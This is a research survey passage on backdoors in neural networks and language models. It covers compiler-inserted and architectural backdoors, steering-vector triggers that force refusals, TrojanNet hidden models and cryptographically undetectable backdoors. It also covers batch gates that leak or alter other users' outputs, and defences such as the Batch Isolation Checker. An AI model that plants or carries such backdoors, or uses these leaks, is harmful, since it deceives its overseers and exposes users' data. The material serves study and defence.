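Without an original to compare against, the defender has to look for suspicious structures. Langford and colleagues found that the compiled graph is one of the clearest places to look for separate and interleaved paths, and they advise checking it after the last optimisation. They warn that part of YOLOv5, a harmless and widely used object-detection network, looks a lot like a backdoor. One common drawing tool shows only components with learned weights, so it leaves out most architectural backdoors.

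They also suggest rejecting any graph in which several operations without learned weights follow one another, unless the sequence is on an approved list of harmless cases. A list of forbidden combinations would be much weaker. Their automated search found 1,067 exact ways to build one basic logic gate using only four standard operations, and 7,709 more that were nearly exact.

Scanners that look for such shapes are already in use. Childress and colleagues report that one from the security company Protect AI examined 4.47 million model versions and raised 352,000 findings of all kinds, some of which it labelled architectural backdoors. In one passage of their survey, they describe related findings from the company as the first confirmed examples of insertion during compilation or export, but elsewhere they treat the suspicious branches as unconfirmed, noting that no public analysis has shown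 that anyone can trigger them. The second reading is safer because harmless networks can easily resemble backdoored ones.

### Backdoors that appear during compilation

Checking the source code cannot reveal a backdoor that a compiler adds afterwards. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) uses a modified compiler to insert a backdoor while translating the model, so the backdoor is absent from the training data, the weights and the architecture as the developer wrote it. The attack had a 100% success rate and no effect on clean inputs. The paper describes three ways the backdoor could reach a victim: through a model compiled by someone else, a tampered copy of the compiler, or malicious code contributed to a genuine compiler project.

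The trigger is a pattern of repetition in which the same value recurs at certain positions in the input and not at others. Like a split input pattern, it depends on many positions at once, but a single inserted component checks them all. Under the survey's scheme, this is an added branch rather than a distributed trigger.

Clifford and colleagues argue that nobody could find the trigger by testing, even if they knew its general style. This is convincing for images, where the trigger has 300 bits of entropy (about 2^300 equally likely possibilities), but less so for text, where it has 22 bits (about 4.2 million). A defender who knew the style of the text trigger and could recognise its effect might well be able to try every possibility. Accidental activation is still very unlikely, since the researchers found that the text trigger does not occur anywhere in Wikipedia.

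Their main conclusion is that a defender can reliably detect some backdoors only at the stage where the attacker inserts them. They call for assurance of provenance, a verifiable record of where the data, architecture, compiler and hardware came from. Comparing the source graph with the compiled one could expose an added branch, but only if the defender can read the compiled version and trusts the tools that display it.

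A later attack needs no malicious compiler. Compilers routinely reorder calculations, and because computers round their results, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a very slightly different total. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) exploited this in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*. In tests with three standard compilers, the outputs before and after compilation differed by less than about a millionth, and the predicted labels on sampled inputs never changed. The researchers then prepared models that amplify these differences when a trigger is present. Before compilation, the trigger did no better than chance, and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After compilation, the attack success rate was 100%, and the compiled model agreed with the original on all the clean inputs tested.

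This compiler-based backdoor fits the idea of a split trigger better than many of the examples usually given that label. The compiler is genuine and the model behaves properly when tested by itself, but the backdoor appears once the model is compiled. Comparing the original and compiled graphs would not help much, because the compiler makes only the changes it is supposed to make. The obvious precaution is to run backdoor tests on the compiled model as well as the original, since people use the compiled one.

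Chen and colleagues also examined 100 popular models that they had not altered. For 31 of them, they found "natural triggers" that change the prediction once the model is compiled. Nobody planted these triggers, so they are not backdoors in the usual sense. The researchers found them by looking for inputs on which a model's two highest scores were almost tied, because a tiny rounding difference can then change the prediction.

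### A backdoor in models that read images and text

Langford and colleagues experimented on image classifiers. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, applied the approach to models that process images and text together. Their detector checks the text for a chosen word or character. When it finds this trigger, the model adds a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers, to the activations at one layer. The new activations are h + T × s, where h is the normal activations, s is the steering vector, and T is 1 with the trigger and 0 without it.

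The steering vector is the difference between the model's average activations on two sets of examples, such as requests it refuses and requests it answers. In this example, adding the vector pushes the model towards refusing. In tests on two models that answer questions about pictures, this made them refuse harmless questions 98.7% to 100% of the time. Other vectors made them judge every harmful test image harmless, or name the wrong car manufacturer in at least 99% of cases. Accuracy without the trigger did not change.

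In image search, one vector raised the share of top results showing women from 15.2% to 65.1%, but the share of searches that returned the correct image first fell from 34.8% to 11.7%, a drop that a user might well notice. The trigger in the question-answering tests was an everyday word that ordinary users would type by accident, so a real attacker would need a rarer trigger to stay hidden for long.

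In Langford and colleagues' terms, this backdoor is closest to a separate path. The detector reads the input and the payload acts deep inside the model, but the backdoor has only one detector, one signal and one point where the payload acts. The backdoor also depends on weights that the attacker knows. Further training would leave the detector intact, because the numbers that stand for words don't change, but extensive retraining could change how the later layers respond to the steering vector. Briglia and colleagues did not test this, so their result is weaker evidence of persistence than the CIFAR-10 experiments.

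In their user study, 14 people, 11 of them students and three from industry, were given a clean and a backdoored version of the code for two models. Before any warning, eight preferred the backdoored version of one model and ten preferred the backdoored version of the other. After a warning and five more minutes, one person had found one of the two backdoors, and the other 13 had found neither. The extra code made up at most 1.5% of each file. A program that lists the differences between two files would have shown it to participants immediately. This suggests that they failed because they read the code unaided, and the study is little evidence against comparing code with an original.

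The paper's abstract proposes an audit that inspects the executable logic distributed with a model, but the system built for the paper instead measures how much the activations change from each layer to the next while the model runs. It raises an alarm when the pattern differs from that of clean inputs. In one model it detected all 500 triggered inputs, with false alarms on 2.6% of clean ones. In the image-search model it detected 1,386 of 1,500, with false alarms on 9.9%. It also correctly identified the word responsible in 99.8% and 94.0% of cases, respectively, so a single alarm can lead the defender to the trigger.

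That is useful monitoring, but it does not audit the code. It can find the backdoor only after someone has used the trigger, and at a false-alarm rate of 2.6%, a service with a million clean requests a day would have 26,000 false alarms to sort through. The method also benefits from this backdoor making its whole change at one layer. Briglia and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who spread the change over several layers might produce a weaker signal, and they did not test their monitor against such a backdoor.

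## Hidden models and conditions protected by a secret key

A backdoor's condition can be a secret key instead of a visible mark. In TrojanNet, which Childress and colleagues call a classic distributed trigger, someone applies the key to the model's weights to turn the model into a different one. Cryptographic backdoors have the check built into the model, so an attacker with the key only needs to send a suitable input.

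### One set of weights for two tasks

Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020), in *TrojanNet*, the paper cited earlier under another title, trained each network on two tasks at once. With its weights in their normal order, the network performs a public task, such as recognising traffic signs. When a key reorders the weights within each layer, the network performs a secret task, such as identifying people.

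Suppose a single neuron has weights 3, 1, −2 and −1, and its inputs record whether a sign is red, octagonal, yellow and diamond-shaped. A stop sign has the first two features and scores 3 + 1 = 4. A yellow warning sign has the last two and scores −2 − 1 = −3, so a positive score means "stop sign".

The key reorders the weights as third, first, fourth and second, which gives −2, 3, −1 and 1. The four inputs now record whether a person has glasses, a beard, long hair and a hat. The wanted person has a beard and a hat and scores 3 + 1 = 4, while a passer-by with glasses and long hair scores −2 − 1 = −3. With the weights in their public order, the wanted person scores 0 and the passer-by scores 1, so the neuron would pick out the passer-by.

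Training has to find numbers that work in both orders. If w is the weights and w_π is the same weights after the key has reordered them, training minimises the joint loss

L(w) = L_public(w) + L_secret(w_π),

where each term is the average error on that task's examples. At each step, the training procedure works out how the secret task would change the reordered weights, moves those changes back to the original positions and adds them to the changes for the public task. In ordinary training on several tasks, the tasks share useful features, such as a detector for edges. Here they share only the numbers.

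The attacker can generate the whole reordering from a key of a few hundred bits instead of storing it, which would take up as much space as the model. Similar keys generate unrelated reorderings, so a nearly correct key is no better than a random one.

Guo and colleagues tested this with ResNet50, a larger relative of the ResNet18 network described above. One network trained on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, reached 94.36% and 97.96% accuracy. Separate networks reached 94.45% and 97.94%, and differences this small are within the variation between training runs. The researchers then put four tasks into one network, each with its own key:

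| Task | Accuracy of a separate network | Accuracy when four tasks share one network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.45% | 93.83% |
| CIFAR-100 (images in 100 classes) | 75.14% | 74.89% |
| House numbers | 97.94% | 97.73% |
| German traffic signs | 97.61% | 97.52% |

Even with ten keys, accuracy fell by an average of only 1.5% on CIFAR-10 and 2.9% on CIFAR-100. ResNet18 lost more accuracy, which supports the researchers' explanation that hidden models use capacity the public task does not need.

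### How hard a hidden model is to find

A defender who suspects a secret task, such as face recognition, could test the model on labelled faces. With the weights in their public order, the model would do no better than a random network, so the defender would have to find out whether another order works. Guo and colleagues state this as the decision problem of whether any reordering of a given network's weights brings its average error on a set of labelled examples below a given threshold.

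They prove that this problem is NP-complete for two common measures of error in regression and two in classification. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. It is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every other problem in NP. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

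For classification, the proof starts from a puzzle called cyclic ordering. Given a list of triples such as (a, b, c), the goal is to arrange all the items so that each triple runs the right way round a circle. The orders a, b, c and b, c, a both work, but c, b, a does not. The researchers turn each triple into three test examples for a very simple model whose weights are the numbers from 1 to n. The examples check whether b's weight is larger than a's, c's larger than b's, and a's larger than c's. These cannot all be true, and two of them are true exactly when the triple runs the right way. A reordering of the weights therefore gets two-thirds of the examples right only if it solves the puzzle, so a fast and always correct detector would solve every such puzzle quickly.

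Guo and colleagues prove that detecting a hidden model is NP-complete, which doesn't establish their conclusion that it is computationally infeasible. NP-completeness concerns a problem's hardest cases, and the cases in the proof are tiny linear models with specially chosen test sets. Many NP-complete problems are easy in most practical cases, so cryptographers ask for a stronger property, that the problem be hard for the random cases a real key generator produces. Nobody has proved this for trained networks with hidden models.

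Finding a reordering that performs well on a second task also does not show that anyone hid a model. The researchers took harmless networks trained on one task and rearranged their weights to match a network trained on another as closely as possible. The rearranged CIFAR-100 network scored 90.6% on CIFAR-10, and those for house numbers and traffic signs scored 91.46% and 89.51%. A TrojanNet trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with the same kind of normalisation scored 92.84%. A detector with a 90% threshold would flag two of the three harmless networks.

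In that experiment the information about CIFAR-10 came from the rearrangement, which the researchers worked out from a finished CIFAR-10 network. A short key cannot hold that much information. A defender who tried only the orders that short keys generate should see few false alarms, because a wrong key leaves the network at chance level. A random key of a few hundred bits has far too many possible values to try, but the researchers suggest that the key could be a memorable password. A defender who knew the generator and had guessed the secret task could test a billion common passwords in about 28 hours on 1,000 machines, if each test took a tenth of a second.

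A hidden model can be much easier to detect from its stored normalisation values. Many networks, including the ResNet50 models in the table, use batch normalisation, which rescales activations using averages recorded during training. Reordered weights produce different activations, so each secret task needs its own set of averages. A model file with two sets for every layer is an obvious sign of a second task. The researchers acknowledge this flaw, which all their most accurate models have.

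They also tested group normalisation, which stores no such averages. For the CIFAR-10 and house-number pair, accuracy was 93.09% and 97.39%, close to the 93.35% and 97.87% of separate networks. With four tasks, however, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell to 90.04%. A model with a single set of averages, or none, may therefore still contain hidden models.

### Whether TrojanNet has a distributed trigger

The hidden model takes its weights from every layer, and no weight has a suspicious role of its own. The weights in each layer must also be in the right order, so leaving one layer unshuffled would probably ruin the secret task. This resembles the survey's description of a distributed trigger, in which every part is necessary and none looks malicious.

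But these parts are not partial signals, because they all follow from one key, which someone has to apply to the weights before the secret task can run. Marks on a traffic sign cannot start that task, however they are combined. Childress and colleagues write elsewhere in their survey that a "tiny pixel key" triggers TrojanNet, but the key in the original paper controls the order of the weights and does not involve pixels. TrojanNet is also not an architectural backdoor, since its operations and connections are those of an ordinary ResNet50 and its secret is in the trained weights.

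TrojanNet keeps its payload in the network's weights and its detector in separate software or hardware, which waits for a signal and then reorders the weights. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method turns the problem of hiding a malicious model into the older problem of hiding a malicious program. A defender can therefore look for code that rewrites weights, or check that the weights in memory still match the delivered file.

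### Conditions that the model checks itself

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest company. The company keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by altering the application slightly. They define two levels of secrecy for such a backdoor. It is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the model from a clean one by sending it inputs and reading the outputs. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish them even with the complete model, including its weights.

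One black-box construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but not forge one. The backdoored classifier treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. A checker runs alongside the ordinary classifier and takes over the output if the signature is valid.

The proof covers every classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Without the signing key, nobody can efficiently find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ, even if they have the weights. Seeing one triggered application does not help them create another, because its signature is not valid for a different application.

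The signature check acts like a very strict AND over the signature's bits. An almost correct signature produces no sign that it is close, so the word-by-word search described earlier would make no progress. Within the model, however, a single checker verifies the whole signature, so the detector is not distributed.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out that the checker's logic is explicit in the weights and easy for an inspector to find. A defender can see that the model checks for a signature but cannot work out the key. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working version for image classifiers and notes that checking the signature adds considerable overhead.

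Further training may not remove the checker. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method. A customer who tried to adapt such a network would notice that training had no effect. The researchers add that most natural versions of the signature checker resist gradient descent even without this conversion. Someone who finds the checker could still delete it.

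Draguns and colleagues (2024) brought the idea to language models by building cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights. According to Eggen and colleagues, these backdoors are "unelicitable", meaning that no polynomial-time attacker or defender can find an input that activates them, even with full access to the weights. The construction is not fully white-box undetectable, so a defender might still discover the circuit and could then reject the model or cut the circuit out. The restoring test described earlier might also reveal what the backdoor does, by setting the circuit's output to "valid" without a valid input.

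### Secrets in weights that look random

The 2022 paper's white-box result applies to a much narrower group of models, in which the first layer's weights are random and fixed and training adjusts only the layer above. The attacker follows the agreed training method on the agreed data but draws the random weights from a distribution that contains a secret pattern. In one version, adding the key to any input flips the sign of every first-layer feature, which reverses the classifier's answer.

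Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can distinguish these weights from weights without a backdoor if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. A second version, for networks with ReLU neurons, relies on the hardness of a problem called sparse PCA. The defender sees many lists of random numbers and must decide whether they vary slightly more than expected along one hidden direction that involves only a few positions. A fast algorithm for the lattice problems or for sparse PCA would remove the corresponding guarantee.

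Of the backdoors in this section, these come closest to meeting the survey's requirement that no component look malicious. Neither any single weight nor the full set of weights stands out. But the trigger is a single change to the input that shifts many features, and the proof does not require every feature to respond. The trigger is therefore closer to a sum of many small effects than to a strict combination of partial signals.

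This construction has other weaknesses. Anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker changes it can obtain the key by subtracting one from the other. The proof covers only networks with one hidden layer. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the lattice version, someone without the key can efficiently produce stronger misleading inputs than the key provides, so the hidden backdoor gives its owner no special power.

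Their own construction works for deep networks if the first layer is fixed, random and compresses its input, the inputs are whole numbers, and the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. The attacker knows a secret list of numbers that can be added to any input with almost no effect on the output. The model can therefore give nearly the same output for two quite different images. This could let a forged face match a real one, for example, but it doesn't let the attacker choose the output freely.

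The guarantee holds even against a detector with unlimited computing power. If the first layer turns n inputs into m outputs, the total variation distance between the backdoored and honest models is at most about √(m/n), which limits how well any test can tell them apart. With 100 inputs for each output, the limit is roughly 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, so the best possible test would be right at most about 55% of the time. Honest models of this kind also process some pairs of different inputs almost identically. The attacker's advantage is knowing these pairs, which nobody else can find efficiently if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

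*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) covers any training method, but only if the developer obfuscates the finished model. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can understand how it works. The paper's backdoors are white-box undetectable, and seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones. The proof assumes that one-way functions and a very strong form of obfuscation exist. It compares the backdoored model with an honest model that the developer has also obfuscated, so the guarantee does not help an attacker where developers normally release readable weights. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this kind of obfuscation far from practical.

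Two papers from May 2026 try to extend white-box undetectability to ordinary image classifiers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) add a hidden sparse signal to a trained model's weights and cover it with random noise. On CIFAR-10, their attack succeeded 93.5% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the network, and three existing detectors did little better than guessing. They prove that finding the signal is at least as hard as sparse PCA. However, the proof compares the backdoored model with the original model plus similar noise, not the original alone.

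Eggen and colleagues object that normal training would not produce this noisy reference model. Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that a sound detector should accept the noisy model because it gives the same answers as the original. Their argument is reasonable for a detector that looks only for backdoors, but a customer can refuse a model for other reasons, such as unexplained noise in the weights or the loss of 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points of clean accuracy. Eggen and colleagues avoid the noisy reference by strengthening a direction that the network has already learned, but they only conjecture that nobody can detect the change.

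### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without knowing whether there is one, and TrojanNet looks like an easy case. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the positions of the weights but not the network's outputs. The secret key would then put the weights in the wrong order. Shuffling the neurons of every delivered model should therefore destroy any hidden model and leave the public one intact, unless the attacker's software can undo the shuffle. Guo and colleagues did not test this.

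To guard against backdoors in random weights, the customer can supply the random numbers and demand proof that the developer used them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest this but note that such proofs take the developer far more work than training. The method also requires an agreed training procedure, so it suits a customer who is paying for computing power but not one who is paying for expertise.

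The 2022 paper also analyses smoothing, in which the defender adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers. This blocks triggers that are much smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, and too much noise makes the model useless. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) adds that an attacker who wants to control the answer for one input can corrupt all the inputs around it, so that averaging nearby answers gives the attacker's result.

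The 2024 paper compares its alternative to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. Suppose a program adds numbers but gives a wrong answer for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y reliably, the user picks a random number u and asks the program for x + u, then y − u, then the sum of those two results, which cancels u. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³), so repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common result almost always gives the right answer.

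The same idea can work on a model if the true relationship it predicts has a suitable form. Suppose a house's price is very nearly a weighted sum of its features. To price one house, the defender picks random points on a straight line through it, gets the model's prices for them and uses those prices to extrapolate to the original house. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of occasional bad predictions. The attacker can corrupt the model's predictions on only a small share of inputs without spoiling its general accuracy, and cannot know in advance which points the defender will use. The number of detectors in the backdoor doesn't matter, because the defender never looks inside the model.

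Goldwasser and colleagues prove versions of this for relationships close to linear or polynomial functions. For another group, which includes shallow decision trees, they can produce an entire clean model. The security assumptions concern only the true relationship, not the suspect model, whose general accuracy the defender can measure. But the accuracy requirement can be very strict. In the basic linear version with 1,000 features, guaranteeing a price to within $20,000 requires a model that is within $1 on almost all ordinary inputs. A refined version amplifies errors less if the errors in the true prices are not malicious. None of the theorems covers street signs or human language, and the researchers describe their results as preliminary.

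Practical attempts to remove backdoors from image classifiers have been less successful. Choudhary and colleagues found that further training weakened their backdoor in some models but not reliably. Eggen and colleagues tried five defences, including pruning and adding noise to the weights, and none removed their backdoor without making the model unusable.

A defender can also leave the model unchanged and try to recognise a triggered input when it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses this as a game. The attacker chooses an original model, receives a random input as the trigger, and changes the model so that it gives a different answer on that input and on few others. The defender then receives either the original model with a random input or the changed model with the trigger, and must say which pair it received. The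 trigger has to be random because the defender might have no way to tell the two models apart if the attacker could choose it.

An efficient defence provably exists for any class of models that an algorithm can efficiently learn from examples. For decision trees of moderate size with uniformly random inputs, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once. For the class of all polynomial-size circuits, no efficient defence exists if strong obfuscation is possible. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, but the impossibility proof relies on circuits designed to hide their workings, so a defence might still work for networks that come from ordinary training.

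## Gates that leak between users in one batch

Most of the backdoors described so far change the model's answer to the input that carries the trigger. In the designs of Küchler and colleagues, one user's trigger changes or leaks another user's answer. The survey lists these batch gates as an example of a distributed trigger.

### Why servers process users together

Running a large model for one request at a time wastes much of the hardware's capacity. In batched inference, a server collects requests from several users, runs the model once on all of them and sends each user their own result. The batch has one row per user. The model applies the same weights to every row and should never combine rows, so one user's answer should not depend on another user's request. Security researchers call this property non-interference.

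Some models break this isolation without any backdoor. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. Some of these models limit how many tokens an expert accepts from a batch, so users in the same batch compete for places. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) showed in a toy experiment that one user's queries can use this competition to change the model's answers to other users. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes how an attacker can also use it to check guesses about another user's prompt. Küchler and colleagues call this leakage inefficient, and built gates that leak far more in models of any design.

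### Set, Get and Steer

The attacker first has to alter the model's graph, for instance while converting a public model to another file format and sharing the result. Later, the attacker sends an ordinary request whose prompt begins with the trigger. Suppose user 1 is the attacker and user 2 is the victim.

- Set replaces user 2's output with user 1's. The attacker could ask the model to write a fraudulent message, which user 2 would receive as the answer to an unrelated question.
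- Get copies user 2's output to user 1. User 2's own answer stays the same, so user 2 has no reason to suspect anything.
- Steer pushes user 2's activations in a chosen direction, which can make the model refuse a harmless request, for example.

A language model chooses each token from a list of scores. The Set and Get gates copy this whole list from one row of the batch to another, so they work by construction. Küchler and colleagues therefore assigned them a 100% success rate without running experiments.

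That figure assumes both users are in the same batch and in the rows the gate expects. The published example reads the trigger from the first row and copies from the second, but a server may assign rows at random. In a batch of eight, the attacker would land in the first row one time in eight, and would have to keep trying or build a gate for every row. The attacker also cannot choose who else is in the batch. Küchler and colleagues accept that this complicates attacks on a particular person, and see indiscriminate eavesdropping or phishing as the larger threat.

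Set and Get move only outputs, so neither reveals the victim's question. Steer can make the model repeat the question at the start of the victim's answer, but the attacker would presumably also need Get to read it.

Steer's success depends on how the model responds to altered activations, so it has to be measured. In each of three language models, the researchers trained a change to one or two layers, applied it when the trigger was present, and tested it on 100 random texts. They tried seven placements per model. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates, with the rate for the unmodified model in brackets.

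| Goal | Gemma (2 billion weights) | Qwen2-VL (2 billion) | Apertus (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the user's question | 7% to 88% (8%) | 83% to 100% (6%) | 86% to 99% (5%) |
| Refuse to help | 9% to 100% (0%) | 40% to 100% (29%) | 25% to 100% (11%) |
| Threaten to report the user | 3% to 99% (2%) | 85% to 100% (0%) | 34% to 100% (0%) |

The effect depends heavily on which layer is changed. In Gemma, changing the second layer made the model repeat the question 10% of the time, compared with 88% for the third layer. This dependence gives little protection, because an attacker can try every layer beforehand and use the best one. The refusal test is generous because it counts any output containing the word "sorry", which explains why the unmodified Qwen model scored 29%. The researchers do not report whether Steer disturbed the answers of other users in the batch.

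### Which part of the gate is split

While a language model writes an answer, it stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. The detector is in one attention head of the first layer. It reduces the stored results for the start of the attacker's prompt to one number and compares it with a constant. Because those results stay stored, the trigger remains active until the answer is finished.

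The trigger is one phrase at the start of one prompt, so there are no partial signals to combine, and detection is not spread over layers or heads. A victim has to be in the batch, but the victim's input is not a second signal because its content makes no difference.

The attacker has split the route. It starts in user 1's row in the first layer and ends in a later layer or at the output, where it changes user 2's row or copies from it. An inspector would have to follow both users' data to see the leak. Following only user 1's data as far as the detector would show a number being computed and compared with another, and following only user 2's data through the layers might show nothing unusual until the last step.

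Küchler and colleagues say that their design falls outside Langford and colleagues' taxonomy, although its path looks much like a separate one. They don't explain why, but the likely reason is that the taxonomy describes backdoors that change the model's answer to a triggered input and has no category for those that move data between users.

Childress and colleagues are right that each piece looks harmless. The gates select, add, compare and copy numbers, as ordinary models do. In Gemma, Set and Get together add 19 operations to more than 4,000, and 8 kilobytes to a 5.7-gigabyte file. But a small addition is not necessarily distributed. All three attacks use the same kind of detector, so a defender who disabled it would stop any of them.

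The gates are probably less durable than the backdoors that Langford and colleagues built for image networks. The detector's constant comes from running the trigger phrase through the model's existing weights. If someone retrained the first layer from scratch, the phrase would produce a different number, which would be unlikely to match the constant. The connection between users would still be in the graph, but nobody would know what input would activate it. Küchler and colleagues report no retraining experiment.

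### Following each user's data through the graph

The same researchers built a defence, the Batch Isolation Checker, which works out whose data could reach each output. This is a form of information-flow analysis, a method that security researchers already use to find software that leaks private data. The checker analyses the graph before anyone puts the model into service, in three stages:

1. It gives every number in user 1's input the label (1,1), every number in user 2's input the label (2,2), and so on. The two entries are the smallest and largest user numbers whose data could have influenced the value. Weights and other constants get a neutral label.
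2. It follows the labels through every operation. When an operation combines two values, the result takes the smaller of the two first entries and the larger of the two second entries. Combining (1,1) with (2,2) therefore gives (1,2). Combining any label with the neutral one leaves it unchanged.
3. It compares the labels at the outputs with the expected ones. User 1's output should have the label (1,1). If it has (1,2), user 2's data could have influenced it, and the model fails.

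In symbols, the rule for combining labels is

(a, b) ⋆ (c, d) = (min(a, c), max(b, d)),

and the neutral label is (+∞, −∞), which never changes a minimum or a maximum.

Recording every user behind each number would take a lot of resources for a large batch. The pair is enough because the checker only has to detect whether more than one user contributed. A label of (1,3) shows a leak, even though it doesn't show whether user 2 contributed. Further operations can only lower the first entry or raise the second, so a mixed label can never become clean again.

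Some operations need their own rules. Reshaping a block of numbers only moves the labels with the numbers. Picking out a row is harmless if the row number is a constant, but if it depends on a user's data, the choice of row carries information about that user. The checker therefore follows both the values an operation moves and the data its choices depend on.

In the Get gate, the detector's signal depends only on the attacker's prompt, so the checker labels it (1,1). The gate uses that signal to choose between user 1's scores, labelled (1,1), and user 2's scores, labelled (2,2). Because either could be chosen, the checker labels the result (1,2). It catches the gate because this result goes to user 1's output, where only (1,1) is acceptable. In the Steer gate, multiplying the signal by a constant vector leaves its label at (1,1), and adding the product to user 2's activations changes their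 label to (1,2).

None of this requires the defender to know the trigger or to find any operation suspicious. A tester who did not know the trigger could run the same request beside many different neighbours and still miss the gate. Splitting the route into more steps, or the detector across more heads, would not help the attacker, because the data still has to cross from one user to another somewhere, and the label records the crossing.

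The proof covers only isolation between users. The checkerboard backdoor changes the answer only for the image that contains the checkerboard, so its output would have a clean label and the model would pass the check. The checker can also raise false alarms. If a model added user 2's number to user 1's and then subtracted it, the result would have a mixed label even though user 2 had no effect on it. Küchler and colleagues did not measure a detection rate for their own gates because the rules guarantee that the checker flags them.

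### What the checker found in public models

Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 ONNX model files from 519 collections on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. ONNX is a common format for exchanging models between software systems. Checking even the most complex model took less than 30 minutes on a rented server.

The checker proved that 361 files had no leaks between users for the one set of input sizes tested, and it found leaks in 269. It reached neither verdict on the other 1,050. The analysis could end early because a file was faulty, the model did not use batching, some sizes could not be fixed in advance, or the model contained an operation the checker had no rule for.

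Of the 630 files with a verdict, 43% leaked. This share probably doesn't hold for models in general, because the researchers deliberately selected 8-bit and 16-bit versions of each model, and the leaks came from a method of converting numbers to 8 bits. They traced the leaks, which they describe as unintended, to a single standard operation that the models' developers used for efficiency.

### How one user's numbers change another's rounding

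Quantization stores numbers in a coarser format to save memory and time. An 8-bit format has only 256 levels, so the software has to choose a scale, the size of the step between levels. Static quantization fixes the scale in advance, while dynamic quantization computes it from the activations as they arrive.

The operation behind the 269 leaks uses one scale for everything it receives, including the rows of different users. The official definition, ONNX's *DynamicQuantizeLinear*, gives the formula

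scale = (max(0, x_max) − min(0, x_min)) / 255,

where x_max and x_min are the largest and smallest numbers in the input. The operation divides each number by the scale and rounds the result to a whole number, with an offset if some of the numbers are negative.

Suppose user 1's activations range from 0 to 2.55 and include the values 0.334 and 0.26. User 2's activations are also positive. The table shows what user 1's two values become, converted back to the original units, as user 2's largest activation grows.

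| User 2's largest activation | Scale | 0.334 becomes | 0.26 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| 25.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 255 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the two values were scores for two classes, user 1 would have a clear winner in the first case and a tie in the other two. In the first case, user 2 has no influence because user 1's 2.55 sets the scale. User 2 affects the rounding only by having the most extreme number in the batch. The checker flags the operation because taking a maximum over the whole batch combines every user's label, and each number divided by the resulting scale inherits that combined label.

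Changing the scale alone can change a model's answer. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) processed one text at a time and compared a fixed 8-bit scale with one recomputed for each batch. Switching between the two changed 4 of 192 labels from one type of text classifier and none from another.

Küchler and colleagues thought the leak might be difficult to exploit. A year later, *Quantamination* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) used it to recover other users' text under laboratory conditions. The attacker shares a batch of two with the victim and records the probability that the model assigns to its own top token. The attacker then repeats the computation with candidate tokens in the victim's place until the probability matches to within a millionth. On three small language models, the largest with 135 million weights, this recovered 99.6% to 100% of the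 victim's tokens.

The attack is practical because it can confirm each token separately, just as a trigger can be found word by word when its score is measurable. For a model trained on children's stories, recovering similar stories took an average of 424 guesses per token, compared with about 25,000 for a random search. Recovering news text from the same model took 7,489 guesses per token, and only 8 of 100 attempts finished within the four-hour limit. The accuracy figures exclude the unfinished attempts.

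With images of handwritten digits, the attacker could usually pick out the victim's exact image from 10,000 candidates. When that image was not among the candidates, the attacker guessed the digit correctly only 10% to 16% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

A commercial service is harder to attack. Foerster and colleagues sent the same prompt to one 20 times with random token selection turned off, and the probabilities still varied noticeably. They did not demonstrate the attack on a live service, and that much noise would make it hard to get the match to within a millionth that the attack needs. Although the leak is real, the evidence that outsiders could use it at scale is still weak.

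It is also easy to remove. A separate scale for each token keeps one user's input from affecting another's results, and on modern chips it can be faster and more accurate than a shared scale. Foerster and colleagues found that several systems for serving language models already use separate scales by default for 8-bit integers. The shared scale was still the default in one 8-bit mode of vLLM, a widely used serving system, and in the dynamic quantization tools of ONNX Runtime and PyTorch.

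### What the proof leaves out

The checker can certify a model only if it has a rule for every operation in the graph. Developers keep inventing operations, so the rules will always lag somewhat behind. An unsupported operation leaves the model without a verdict, which a cautious operator should treat as a failure.

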